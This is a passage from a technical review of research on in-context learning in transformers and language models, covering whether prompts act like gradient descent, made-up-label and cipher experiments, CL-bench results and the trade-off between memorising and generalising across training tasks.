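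Transformers did this well, much better than recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one symbol at a time. The transformers' predictions were close to those of an n-gram model, which counts what has followed each short sequence of symbols. If "ab" has occurred eight times in the prompt and "c" followed six times, the n-gram model gives "c" a probability of about 75%. The researchers also found attention heads, separate units within an attention layer, that do this kind of counting. This counts as learning in a plain sense, because the statistics come from the prompt and the test language did not appear in training.

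Xie and colleagues trained their model on synthetic text from a closely related kind of process, and after training on five concepts it failed on new ones. Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers on many different languages, and these succeeded on new ones. The same kind of network can therefore end up with or without a general procedure. However, the automata that generated the new languages came from the same random generator as the training ones, so it is unclear how well the procedure would work on languages of a different kind.

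### The prompt as a temporary change of weights

The constructions so far depend on simplified attention or on regression problems. In *Learning without training* (2025, revised 2026), Dherin, Munn and colleagues describe an equivalence that holds much more widely. A transformer passes the output of attention to a feed-forward network, which first multiplies it by a weight matrix W. The prompt changes the output of attention, and the paper shows that a suitable change to W would have the same effect.

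Suppose for illustration that W is just the number 4, and that attention gives 2 for the new input alone and 3 when the demonstrations precede it. The feed-forward network then starts from 4 × 3 = 12. Without the demonstrations, it would also start from 12 if W were 6, because 6 × 2 = 12. The prompt therefore has the effect of raising W by 2. For full matrices the smallest such change is

$$\Delta W=\frac{W\,\big(A(C,x)-A(x)\big)\,A(x)^{\top}}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^{2}}$$

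where A(x) is the output of attention for the new input x alone and A(C, x) is its output when the context C comes first. The change has rank one, which means that it alters how W treats a single direction and leaves all the others alone. In a full transformer, each layer needs a change of this kind and a shift in one other set of weights. Dherin and colleagues checked the result on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the outputs agreed to about one part in a million.

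This weight change is a way of describing the forward pass, not something the network computes. It differs for every new input, so a prompt isn't exactly equivalent to any single fine-tuned model. Dherin and colleagues found a fixed change that approximated a prompt's effect on new inputs, but only in a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression.

The identity is also weak evidence of learning. They point out that it holds for any prompt, including one with no demonstrations, and for any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network. They derive an update for each additional token that has the form of a gradient descent step, but acknowledge that any sequence of additive updates can be written that way with a suitably chosen error function. The evidence for learning therefore has to come from their experiments. On linear regression, the implied weight changes reduced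 the error much as fine-tuning on the same examples did, and pointed in similar directions. Those experiments used small transformers, which Garg and colleagues had already shown can learn to fit lines.

### Do the results carry over to language models?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that this research concerns a different phenomenon from in-context learning in language models. Some weights do make a transformer run gradient descent, but in their view this is little evidence that ordinary pretraining produces such weights.

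Garg, von Oswald, Akyürek and their colleagues trained models on sequences of input-output pairs from the same family of tasks they tested, so their results may not carry over to language models, which train on text that nobody arranged for this purpose. The weights also differ. In the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the matrices are zero, but Shen and colleagues found nothing like this in LLaMa-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters.

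Shen and colleagues' most direct argument is about the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a batch averages over the examples, so shuffling them makes no difference. Language models give different answers when the demonstrations are reordered, so Shen and colleagues conclude that the models are probably not running gradient descent. Versions of gradient descent that process examples one at a time also depend on order, but LLaMa-7B was considerably more sensitive to it than they were.

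Shen and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on four datasets covering news topics, sentiment and inference between sentences. They either put up to eight demonstrations in LLaMa-7B's prompt or fine-tuned the model on the same demonstrations. Prompting was usually more accurate, and the two methods favoured different next words. Fine-tuning on eight news examples gave 42% accuracy, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%. They suggest that a prompted model may recognise the task and draw on prior knowledge, as the selection view holds.

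The results are strong evidence against the claim that language models perform ordinary gradient descent on their demonstrations, but less clear evidence for selection. An ideal selector, which uses Bayesian updating to choose between stored tasks, would give the same result whatever the order of the demonstrations, as would gradient descent. Language models are sensitive to order, so they depart from both. Fine-tuning all 7 billion parameters is also a poor stand-in for an algorithm that fits a small rule inside the network. Shen and colleagues tested updates to single layers, but acknowledge that they could not search every part of the model where such a rule might be. They also accept that their target, equivalence for every task and every pretrained model, may be too strong.

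One reply to the general objection is that small models make it possible to be sure that a task is new. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) gives this as a reason to study them, since the overlap between pretraining and test data is often hard to measure in large models. Shen and colleagues agree that turning to simpler settings is natural, but want those settings to stay close to the real one.

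Another reply is that some findings carry over to natural language. Akyürek and colleagues built the counting heads from their work on invented languages into models with 340 million parameters, and the models' perplexity on ordinary text, a standard measure of prediction error, fell by up to 6.7%. This suggests that counting within a prompt is useful for natural language, but it doesn't establish how much of in-context learning in large models works this way. Garg and colleagues mention earlier work that comes closer to direct evidence, in which GPT-3 achieved non-trivial accuracy on small tables of data and on learning problems in one and two dimensions. They still regard the extent of such learning in large language models as an open question.

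### Is running a known algorithm necessary or sufficient for learning?

Much of this research looks for a match between a transformer and an algorithm that statisticians already know, but a transformer can learn without such a match. The transformer that Garg and colleagues trained on decision trees did better than the standard tree-fitting programs, and nobody has identified its method. Garg and colleagues suggest that researchers might extract a new algorithm from it. It would be odd to deny that the transformer learned an unseen tree just because its method is unknown.

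Matching a known algorithm is not enough to show learning, because the algorithm may only select among existing rules. Suppose a program stores a sentiment score for each review, positive for praise and negative for criticism, and multiplies it by a number a. If a is 1, the program follows ordinary sentiment, and if a is −1, it follows reversed sentiment. On swapped labels, gradient descent would push a from 1 towards −1, but the program could end up only with more or less confident versions of these two rules. Least squares on 20 free coefficients, by contrast, can end up with any linear function of its 20 inputs. Gradient descent can produce either result, so the range of rules a procedure can reach matters more than which algorithm it uses.

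Running a known algorithm doesn't guarantee that a system gets closer to the right rule as it sees more data, which is a reasonable requirement for learning. Suppose the inputs in the earlier example were three times as large, so that x = 3 gives y = 6 and x = 6 gives y = 12. The correct slope is still 2, but one step from zero with the same step size of 0.1 now gives a slope of 0.1 × (3 × 6 + 6 × 12) = 9, and the next step goes further wrong in the other direction. A transformer that runs gradient descent has its step size fixed by pretraining, so it should fail in the same way on inputs much larger than those it trained on. Von Oswald and colleagues observed this in their single-layer models, whose errors grew rapidly outside the training range and matched those of gradient descent as they grew. Identifying the algorithm therefore helps predict which prompts will make the model fail, even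 though it does not settle whether the model learns.

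## New mappings, and the view that stored tasks are combined

Tests of large language models on new mappings differ in how much of the task is new. Some change only the label names, others scramble the words of the inputs, and the most recent put an entire invented legal system or programming language in the prompt.

### Random labels and made-up labels

Pan and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt on 16 classification datasets covering sentiment, toxicity, topics and inference between sentences. The first kind had the true labels. The second had labels chosen at random from the correct set, as in the experiments of Min and colleagues. The third had numbers, letters or symbols in place of the labels, and nothing in the wording revealed the task.

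Random labels test for task recognition, which Pan and colleagues define as a prediction that ignores how the demonstrations pair inputs with labels:

$$p\big(y\mid x_{\text{test}},\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big)=p\big(y\mid x_{\text{test}},\{x_i\},\{y_i\}\big)$$

On the left, the model sees which label belongs to which input. On the right, it sees the same inputs and labels without the pairing, and its prediction doesn't change. Made-up labels test for task learning, because only the pairing shows what "0" or "1" stands for. But models tended to associate "0" with "negative", so Pan and colleagues reassigned the symbols to the classes for every prompt.

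The experiments covered 14 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew and prompts got longer. With eight demonstrations, the smallest GPT-3 model was already about 10 points better than guessing. With made-up labels, small models gained almost nothing from extra demonstrations, but large ones improved steeply. Given 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and the open model OPT-66B were as accurate with made-up labels as with true ones. LLaMA-65B fell short of that but was still improving.

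These results help explain why Min and colleagues saw so little learning. Most of their experiments used models with at most 13 billion parameters and 16 demonstrations, and at that scale models perform only slightly better with true labels than with random ones.

Made-up labels are a mild test, though, because the inputs are ordinary English, which the model can already classify. Accuracy with made-up labels rose more with scale for sentiment than for inference between sentences, where the classes are harder to tell apart. This suggests that models attach new labels most easily to distinctions they already make well.

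Wei and colleagues found a similar dependence on the task. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, even small models beat guessing on film reviews. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM was near chance at 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, and well above chance only at 540 billion. The labels were equally new in both tasks, so the difference most likely comes from what the models already knew about the classes.

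They also tried linear classification, in which the label depends on whether a weighted sum of several numbers exceeds a threshold. Sufficiently large models could do this with "foo" and "bar" as labels, although inputs with many numbers required a very large model. This result is harder to explain under the selection view than the one with relabelled film reviews, because no familiar concept matches a rule with arbitrary weights, so the model can't just rename a class it already has.

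Mappings that contradict a familiar one remain harder than ordinary ones even in long prompts. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) compares ordinary and swapped labels over 100 random draws of demonstrations, using the longest prompts for each model and dataset. Accuracy was usually significantly lower with swapped labels, so the demonstrations had not fully replaced what the models learned in pretraining.

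### Altered responses and altered prompts

Li and colleagues changed either the answers or the questions in a task to try to decide between task selection, meta-learning (their term for the learning-algorithm view) and structured task selection.

Li and colleagues tested the open LLaMA2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, on film reviews, customer reviews and news topics. A response-altered task consistently replaces each label with an unrelated string and leaves the inputs unchanged, while a prompt-altered task changes the inputs and keeps the labels. They scored the models with macro-averaged F1, a measure like accuracy that gives each class equal weight.

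With altered responses, LLaMA2-70B started near chance and climbed above 80% as it received more demonstrations. On film reviews and news topics, it eventually matched its performance with ordinary labels. Even the 7-billion-parameter model did well above chance with 32 demonstrations. With altered prompts, LLaMA2-70B stayed near or below chance, even when the demonstrations filled its context window.

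Li and colleagues conclude that task selection and meta-learning are both wrong. Their evidence against task selection is the success with altered responses. A general learning algorithm should handle altered prompts and altered responses equally well, so the failure on altered prompts contradicts meta-learning.

The argument against meta-learning depends on whether anything could have learned the prompt-altered tasks from so few examples. To check, Li and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on counts of the tokens in the same demonstrations. It reached about 50%, compared with 41% for random guessing. This is a weak control because, although the demonstrations contained some usable information, a competent learner with no knowledge of the scrambled words might also have done badly. The comparison still gives the argument some support, because the regression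 improved steadily with more demonstrations and LLaMA2 did not.

The two alterations also differ in how much there is to learn, because the demonstrations have to reveal the meanings of only a few strings when the responses are altered, but of a whole vocabulary when the prompts are. The performance gap between them rules out a learning algorithm that starts with no prior knowledge, but not one that draws on the model's knowledge of English, since that algorithm would do far better with altered responses.

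In another experiment, Li and colleagues tested the relabelling step alone. The prompt listed labels with their arbitrary replacements, and the model had to give the replacement for a label from the list. LLaMA2-70B averaged about 93% with two labels and 94% with the news topics, but only 60% on DBpedia, a dataset with many more classes. Linear regression on the model's word vectors got almost every mapping right, and its scores on DBpedia didn't correlate with the model's. Li and colleagues count this as further evidence against meta-learning. However, the regression's scores were all close to perfect, so they varied too little to show much correlation. The gap in accuracy is better evidence, but only against the idea that the model uses linear regression.

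### Evidence that models chain stored tasks

Structured task selection needs a definition of chaining. If τ₂ turns an input p into an intermediate answer and τ₁ turns that into a final answer r, Li and colleagues define the combined task as

$$\rho_{\tau_1\circ\tau_2}(r\mid p)=\sum_{\tilde r}\rho_{\tau_1}(r\mid\tilde r)\;\rho_{\tau_2}(\tilde r\mid p)$$

where ρ is the probability that a task gives to an answer and the sum runs over every possible intermediate answer. Suppose for illustration that sentiment sorting gives a warm review "positive" with probability 0.9 and "negative" with probability 0.1. A renaming task then turns "positive" into "bar" 95% of the time and "negative" into "bar" 5% of the time. The combined task answers "bar" with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86.

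If models work this way, a renaming that is hard to learn alone should also be hard to learn as part of a larger task. Li and colleagues drew 500 random renamings and found correlations between 0.34 and 0.42, which they call modest but statistically significant. Even a correlation of 0.42 leaves more than 80% of the variation unexplained, and it could have causes other than chaining. For example, some replacement strings may be hard for the model to produce, which would make both tasks harder.

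Familiar renamings should also be easier than random ones, and they were. On DBpedia, LLaMA2-70B scored 60% with random replacements for the labels, 85% with antonyms, 93% with related keywords and 96% with synonyms.

Li and colleagues then took synonyms of synonyms to show how a seemingly random renaming could come from familiar parts. "Firm" is a synonym of "company" in one sense and of "adamant" in another, so two steps lead from "adamant" to "company". Further steps turned "positive" into "tang" and "negative" into "or". LLaMA2-70B still learned these mappings for film reviews, scoring above 90%, but it generally did worse as the chains got longer.

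This fits the chaining account but doesn't establish it. Words linked by longer chains are also less closely related, which would lower accuracy even if the model learned each pair directly. A long enough chain of synonyms can connect almost any two words, so the hypothesis rules out very few renamings. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show how to build an arbitrary mapping out of natural ones. They tested only LLaMA2 and describe their formal framework as "a bit more vibes-based than we would have liked".

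Their evidence that models combine stored tasks is strongest for tasks that split naturally into a familiar step and a renaming step. The linear classification task in Wei and colleagues' experiments doesn't split that way. Whatever stored skills a model uses there, it has to get the classifier's weights from the demonstrations, and chaining stored tasks does not supply them.

### Reversible and irreversible ciphers

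Readable inputs can reveal the task even when the labels are made up, so *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) leaves the labels unchanged and replaces words in the inputs. In a reversible cipher, every occurrence of a word gets the same substitute, and no two words share one. In an irreversible cipher, each occurrence gets a new random substitute, so there is no pattern to find. In the invented reviews below, the cipher changes "love" and "broke".

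| Review | Label | Reversible cipher | Irreversible cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I love this lamp." | positive | "I river this lamp." | "I river this lamp." |
| "It broke in a week." | negative | "It green in a week." | "It green in a week." |
| "My kids love it." | positive | "My kids river it." | "My kids seven it." |
| "We love the colour." | (none given) | "We river the colour." | "We paper the colour." |

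A reader of the reversible version can work out from the demonstrations that "river" goes with praise, and so label the last review. In the irreversible version, the demonstrations contain nothing relevant to "paper". Both versions leave the same words unchanged, so any help from those words is the same in both. Fang and colleagues therefore measure task learning by the difference in accuracy between the two versions.

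They tested four main models with 20 demonstrations on Amazon product reviews, film reviews, HellaSwag (where the model picks the best ending for a passage) and WinoGrande (where it works out what a pronoun refers to). Guessing would score 25% on HellaSwag and 50% on the others. Each cell gives accuracy with the irreversible cipher, then with the reversible one.

| Dataset (share of vocabulary replaced) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
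|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (60%) | 64.7 → 72.3 | 72.6 → 77.9 | 77.2 → 80.2 | 80.8 → 85.0 |
| Film reviews (50%) | 58.3 → 63.1 | 69.0 → 73.5 | 67.7 → 72.7 | 70.5 → 74.2 |
| HellaSwag (30%) | 29.7 → 31.9 | 52.8 → 62.3 | 25.9 → 26.1 | 37.1 → 36.6 |
| WinoGrande (10%) | 53.7 → 55.5 | 61.3 → 62.5 | 53.4 → 53.1 | 63.5 → 63.5 |

The reversible cipher gave the better result in 13 of the 16 comparisons. The gaps are small, but Fang and colleagues warn against reading them as a sign of weak learning, because a cipher makes any task harder. The gap was about the same for an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and no larger for Llama 3.1 70B, which did better under both ciphers. It is surprising that the gap didn't grow, given Pan and colleagues' finding that task learning grows with model size, although two sizes from one family are too few to settle the question.

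A model could benefit from the reversible cipher without recovering the original words. In the lamp reviews, it only needs to associate "river" with positive labels. That would still be learning from the demonstrations, but it is closer to what Li and colleagues' logistic regression does than to deciphering the text.

Fang and colleagues looked inside Llama 3.1 8B for signs of actual deciphering. They replaced 30 common words and examined how the intermediate layers ranked words just before each replacement. As the reversible substitutions accumulated, the deeper layers came to rank the substitute above the original word. This trend did not appear with the irreversible cipher. They describe the evidence as promising but weak.

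### Why one test succeeds where the other fails

Fang and colleagues found some learning on altered inputs, while Li and colleagues found none. Both used the same collection of film reviews, but their designs differ in several important ways.

Li and colleagues altered the whole prompt, including words such as "Review" and "Sentiment" that mark its parts. In their main tests, Fang and colleagues left the punctuation and at least 40% of the vocabulary unchanged. They also swapped words only with others of similar frequency and, as far as the number of demonstrations allowed, chose demonstrations that contained the substituted words of the test input. Li and colleagues picked demonstrations at random, so a scrambled word in the test review might not have appeared earlier in the prompt.

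The share of replaced words seems especially important. When Fang and colleagues varied it on the Amazon reviews, the gap between the ciphers was largest with about 40% to 60% of the vocabulary replaced. Above about 70%, the task was very hard with either cipher. Li and colleagues' design is at the far end of that range, where Fang and colleagues would also expect failure.

The experiments suggest that models can learn some new word meanings from a prompt when enough familiar text surrounds them, much as a person picks up invented slang while reading a novel. This goes beyond selecting a stored task, but it depends heavily on stored knowledge. Running Li and colleagues' classifier on the reversible ciphers would test this directly. If the classifier gained as much as the language models did, word-label associations would be enough to explain the gap.

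### Separate attention heads for recognition and learning

If recognition and learning are different processes, they might depend on different parts of a model. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) gave each attention head in several open models two scores. The recognition score measures how strongly a head's output pushes the model towards the group of labels used in the demonstrations. The learning score measures how much the output favours the correct label over the others in that group.

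They then switched off the top 3% of each kind in Llama3-8B and averaged the results over seven datasets, with eight demonstrations per prompt. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were allowed labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, accuracy dropped by about 30%, but that share fell by only about 10%.

Results from two changes to the prompts supported the division. When Yang and colleagues scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, which left no meaningful mapping to learn, switching off the learning heads made little difference. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1", switching off the learning heads still mattered, but switching off the recognition heads had little effect.

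The experiments are good evidence that different heads handle recognition and learning, but "learning" means something weaker here than in the dispute. With ordinary labels, a head that uses stored knowledge of sentiment to prefer "positive" for a warm review would get a high learning score, even though the mapping isn't new. Long and colleagues drew a similar distinction between keeping to the label set and telling the classes apart. The recognition heads were also largely the same across datasets, while the learning heads varied. That is easier to explain if learning heads carry knowledge of particular tasks than if they all run one general algorithm.

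The two abilities may also interfere with each other during pretraining. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that they competed and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning. Wang and colleagues then combined the two abilities adaptively at inference, which let two small models outperform a model with more than twice the parameters.

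### New knowledge in long documents

We can learn little from classification with altered words about the models people now use for long, complicated work. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese company Tencent and Fudan University, built a much more demanding test, CL-bench. It has 500 long texts, or contexts, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. A task might be to decide a case under the laws of a fictional country, or to write a drone delivery plan from the documentation of an invented software system. Experts invented the content, altered real material, or used obscure and very recent sources. Without the context, the model that Dou and colleagues tested solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

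The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by five of the ten models tested, all with extended reasoning. The average over all ten was 17.2%.

| Model | All tasks | Specialist knowledge | Rule systems | Procedures | Discovery from data and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 23.7 | 23.8 | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1 | 23.7 | 19.0 | 22.6 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1 | 18.6 | 17.2 | 21.4 | 11.7 |
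| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8 | 15.5 | 17.7 | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 13.8 | 14.2 | 8.0 |

Dou and colleagues conclude that models have yet to achieve effective context learning, but the scoring makes that conclusion look stronger than it is. Each task has 16.6 criteria on average, and an answer counts only if it meets all of them. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about 25% of the tasks. Some criteria also concern format, and more than a third of GPT-5.1's failed answers contained a format error. A model could therefore score low even if it learned most of what the context contains. The models also date from 2025, so newer ones may do better, although GPT-5.2 did worse than its predecessor.

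The discovery column is the most relevant to learning from examples, because its tasks ask a model to infer a law from data or work within a simulated environment. Models did worst on these tasks. Most other tasks in CL-bench depend on rules stated in the context. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traces about 17,500 items in the tasks' specifications to their sources. Of these, 71.6% were stated outright in the task or its context, and only 2.0% came from implicit examples. Applying a stated rule is a different skill from inferring one, so most of CL-bench bears only indirectly on the dispute about demonstrations.

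Epoch AI's page on *CL-bench* describes the benchmark as measuring learning from context rather than recall of memorised facts. The near-zero score without the context supports this for the facts, but it doesn't show that the skills are learned from the context. Dou and colleagues write that the knowledge in their tasks is new, while the model brings the ability to reason with it. A model that applies an invented statute may be doing what it does with any statute, and someone who favours the selection view could call "apply the rules in this text" a single stored task with a very long input.

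### Training on similar material and step-by-step reasoning

Developers can train models on invented material of the same kind. *Context-CoT* (2026) describes fine-tuning two small open models on generated contexts, questions and answers, and worked reasoning from a stronger model. In its main results on CL-bench, their scores rose by 3.79 and 4.53 points, to 12.85% and 7.57%. In an earlier study by Wei and colleagues, instruction tuning made the smallest PaLM model 9.6 points more accurate on tasks with made-up labels.

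After such training, a model tested on a new fictional legal system has not seen that system, but it has practiced on other fictional legal systems. Success still requires learning, because practice cannot reveal the provisions of a newly invented code. However, success is weaker evidence that the model could cope with an unfamiliar kind of task. Kirsch and colleagues' results on altered images support this, since only transformers that had trained on thousands of tasks learned new ones.

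Li and colleagues took the model's most probable label directly, without letting it write anything first. A reasoning model can instead write out possible substitutions, test each one against the demonstrations and correct them. It reads what it has written as it continues, so it can spread the work over thousands of forward passes. A failure to solve a cipher in one pass therefore doesn't show that a reasoning model would fail.

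If a model succeeded by reasoning in writing, that would show it had acquired a new mapping with its weights unchanged, which is task learning by the usual definition. But it would not show that a single forward pass contains a learning algorithm of the kind von Oswald and colleagues describe, because the model might be following a familiar method for solving puzzles, as a person does with pencil and paper.

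On CL-bench, extra reasoning helped only a little. GPT-5.1 solved 21.2% of tasks with low reasoning effort and 23.7% with high effort, and GPT-5.2 gained nothing or got worse in several subcategories. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* also reports limited gains from twelve other methods over giving the model the full context. Among GPT-5.1's failures, 55% involved ignoring something in the context and 62% involved misusing it; some did both. Much of the difficulty seems to be keeping track of long, detailed material, and a model that learns simple mappings well can still fail at that.

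### What a new mapping can and cannot show

A model that follows a made-up mapping has taken information from the demonstrations that it didn't already have. So for the larger models in these experiments, demonstrations do more than pick out a complete stored task. The amount of information needed varies greatly. Relabelling two familiar classes takes very little, while a cipher requires the meanings of many words and a linear rule requires several weights. There is plenty of evidence for relabelling, but much less for ciphers and linear rules.

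To show that a model succeeded because of the demonstrations, researchers need a second prompt that keeps everything except the pattern, as the irreversible cipher does. If the model fails, they need another learner that succeeds on the same demonstrations before they can conclude that the model is unable to learn. A logistic regression that scores nine points above guessing is not enough.

Neither precaution shows whether a model is using a learning algorithm or combining stored tasks. Both accounts predict success on relabelled reviews, and both are compatible with failure when nearly every word is unfamiliar. Testing a model on a mapping that no chain of stored tasks could produce would distinguish the two accounts, but identifying such a mapping requires knowing which tasks the model stored in pretraining.

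## How far success depends on what pretraining contained

Garg and colleagues drew new functions for every training prompt, and their transformer behaved much like least squares. If the training data instead repeat a fixed list of functions, a model can do well by memorising the list. Testing it on functions outside the list will show whether it did. Linear regression suits this test because Bayes' rule gives exact formulas for the best predictions, whether one expects only the functions on the list or any linear function.

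### The memorising and generalising predictors

The memorising predictor is the best predictor for someone who assumes that the task is one of the M tasks seen in training. Researchers call it dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error. Each training task i has its own list of coefficients w⁽ⁱ⁾, and the predictor's estimate is a weighted average of these lists:

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}e^{-E_l/2\sigma^2}}\;w^{(i)},\qquad E_i=\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)\top}x_j\big)^2$$

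Here Eᵢ is the total squared error of task i on the examples in the prompt, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the outputs. A training task that fits the examples badly gets a tiny weight.

The generalising predictor is the best predictor for someone who assumes that the task comes from the whole family from which the training tasks were drawn. If each coefficient in that family follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the best estimate is ridge regression:

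$$\hat w_{\text{gen}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

X holds the inputs of the examples, one per row, y holds their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The training tasks do not appear in this formula.

Suppose that training contained only two tasks, y = x and y = −x, so the stored slopes are 1 and −1. The prompt's true slope is 3, the noise variance is 0.25, and every example happens to be x = 1, y = 3. The slope 1 misses each example by 2 and the slope −1 misses it by 4, so the squared errors are 4 and 16. Dividing by 2σ² = 0.5 gives weights of e⁻⁸ and e⁻³² after one example. The slope 1 has about 26 billion times the weight of the slope −1, and the memorising predictor's estimate is 1 to nine decimal places. Every further example multiplies that ratio by 26 billion, so more examples make the predictor more certain of 1 and never move it towards 3.

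With a single input, the ridge formula reduces to the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x² plus 0.25. After n of these examples the estimate is 3n/(n + 0.25), which is 2.4 after one example, 2.82 after four and 2.95 after sixteen. Ridge regression also pulls the slope towards 0, and a slope at least as far from 0 as 3 has a prior probability of only about 0.3%, but the examples quickly outweigh this prior.

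The memorising predictor can fail even when the true slope lies between two stored ones. If every example is x = 1, y = 0.5, it estimates 0.96 after one example and moves closer to 1, the nearest stored slope, with each further example. Ridge estimates 0.4 after one example and 0.49 after sixteen. The two predictors would be hard to tell apart only if training had contained so many slopes that one was always close to the true slope. That is easy with one coefficient, but with eight it takes a huge number of tasks, so researchers can test which predictor a transformer follows.

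### How many training tasks a transformer needs

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear functions of eight inputs, with up to 16 examples per prompt and a noise variance of 0.25. They trained each transformer on a fixed set of randomly drawn tasks and varied the size of the set between transformers, in some experiments up to about a million tasks. They kept the total amount of training the same, so a larger set meant fewer prompts per task. Their main model had eight layers and saw 128 million prompts. They tested each transformer on its training tasks and on new tasks drawn in the same way, and compared its predictions with those of the two predictors.

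| Number of training tasks | Behaviour of the main model | Effect of more training prompts from the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 64 (2⁶) | Matches the memorising predictor and does badly on new tasks | Moves towards the memorising predictor |
| From about 64 to 16,384 (2¹⁴) | Departs from the memorising predictor and does better than it on new tasks | Moves towards the memorising predictor |
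| 32,768 (2¹⁵) or more | Close to ridge regression on new tasks | Moves towards ridge regression |

Above about 64 tasks, the transformer no longer matches the memorising predictor, but longer training would bring it closer. The threshold is higher, somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, where longer training starts to move the transformer further from that predictor. Raventós and colleagues found the same threshold whether they added prompts by enlarging each training batch or by running more training steps.

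Training rewarded only accurate predictions on the training tasks, and the memorising predictor is optimal for those tasks. A transformer that behaves like ridge regression therefore does worse on its training objective than it could have. It was also trained on many prompts from each task, about 7,800 even when there were 16,384 tasks.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether the transformer had still memorised the tasks, only imprecisely. They replaced each task stored in the memorising predictor with a small cloud of similar tasks, and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred predictor. They also tested whether training had been too short by training a smaller, four-layer model for four times as long. Its threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, did not move.

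They also tested tasks midway between pairs of training tasks. With 32 training tasks, the transformer did as badly as the memorising predictor. With 1,024, it beat the memorising predictor but not ridge regression, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression. The memorising predictor did badly in all three cases, so even the largest training set was too sparse for the transformer to succeed by recalling a similar training task.

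The number of tasks needed also grew slowly with the size of the problem, from roughly 16,000 for eight inputs to 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32. The number of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so a strategy based on near matches would have needed far more than twice as many tasks each time the inputs doubled.

Kirsch and colleagues had already shown, using scrambled images, that the same kind of network can either memorise tasks or learn new ones. Raventós and colleagues add an exact formula for each strategy. With 32 training tasks, their transformer matched the formula for selecting among stored tasks. With 32,768, it matched the formula for estimating coefficients it had never seen.

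The test tasks were new only in a limited sense, since they came from the same normal distribution as the training tasks, had the same number of inputs and were all linear. The experiment shows that a transformer can generalize from a sample of a family of tasks to the whole family, but it provides no evidence about other kinds of tasks.

Whether the results extend to language models is also uncertain, as Raventós and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody knows how to divide a body of text into tasks and count them. Below the threshold, more data from the same tasks made the transformers worse at new ones. They conclude from this, without needing a count, that adding text without adding variety might not help a language model adapt to new tasks.

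### Generalisation that gives way to memorisation

The amount of training matters as well as the number of tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) varies both in three settings and works out the memorising and generalising predictors for each.

- **Balls and urns:** each task is an urn with its own mix of ball types, and the model sees a series of draws and predicts the next one. The memorising predictor averages over the urns seen in training, weighted by how well each explains the draws. The generalising predictor counts the draws and adds one to each count. If there are eight types and six of the first ten balls are red, it gives red a probability of 7/18, or 39%.
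- **Linear regression:** this has the same form as in Raventós and colleagues' experiments.
- **Classification:** the prompt lists noisy copies of items with their labels, then one more item whose label is missing. The memorising predictor recalls the item's label from training and ignores the prompt. The generalising predictor looks for the matching item in the prompt and copies its label.

In all three settings, transformers trained on few tasks behaved like the memorising predictor, and those trained on many behaved like the generalising one. Transformers trained on a moderate number of tasks first behaved like the generalising predictor and later in training like the memorising one. Earlier researchers had seen this shift in classification and called it transience. A model can therefore succeed on new tasks at one point in training and fail on them later, although its training data never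 changed.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain both effects as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The memorising predictor has a lower loss, meaning a smaller error on the training tasks, but it is more complex because it has to contain a description of every one of them. Their formula gives the logarithm of the odds that a transformer follows the memorising predictor rather than the generalising one:

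$$\eta=\gamma\,N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta K^{\beta}$$

N is the number of training steps, ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in loss, and ΔKᵝ is the penalty for its extra complexity. α, β and γ describe how the network learns, and Wurgaft and colleagues estimated them from the transformers' behaviour. They estimated each predictor's complexity as the compressed size of the code and data it needs. The transformer's predictions should match the generalising predictor's when η is well below zero, match the memorising predictor's when η is well above zero, and be a weighted average of the two in between.

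Suppose for illustration that α is 0.5, γ times ΔL is 0.02 and the complexity penalty is 10. After 10,000 steps, η is 0.02 × 100 − 10 = −8, and the memorising predictor has a weight of about 0.03%. Its weight reaches 50% after 250,000 steps, when the two terms are equal, and 98% after 490,000. More training tasks make the memorising predictor more complex and usually reduce its advantage in loss. If the penalty doubles to 20 and γ times ΔL halves to 0.01, the weights become equal after four million steps, 16 times as many. With enough tasks, this may happen so late that nobody trains long enough to see it.

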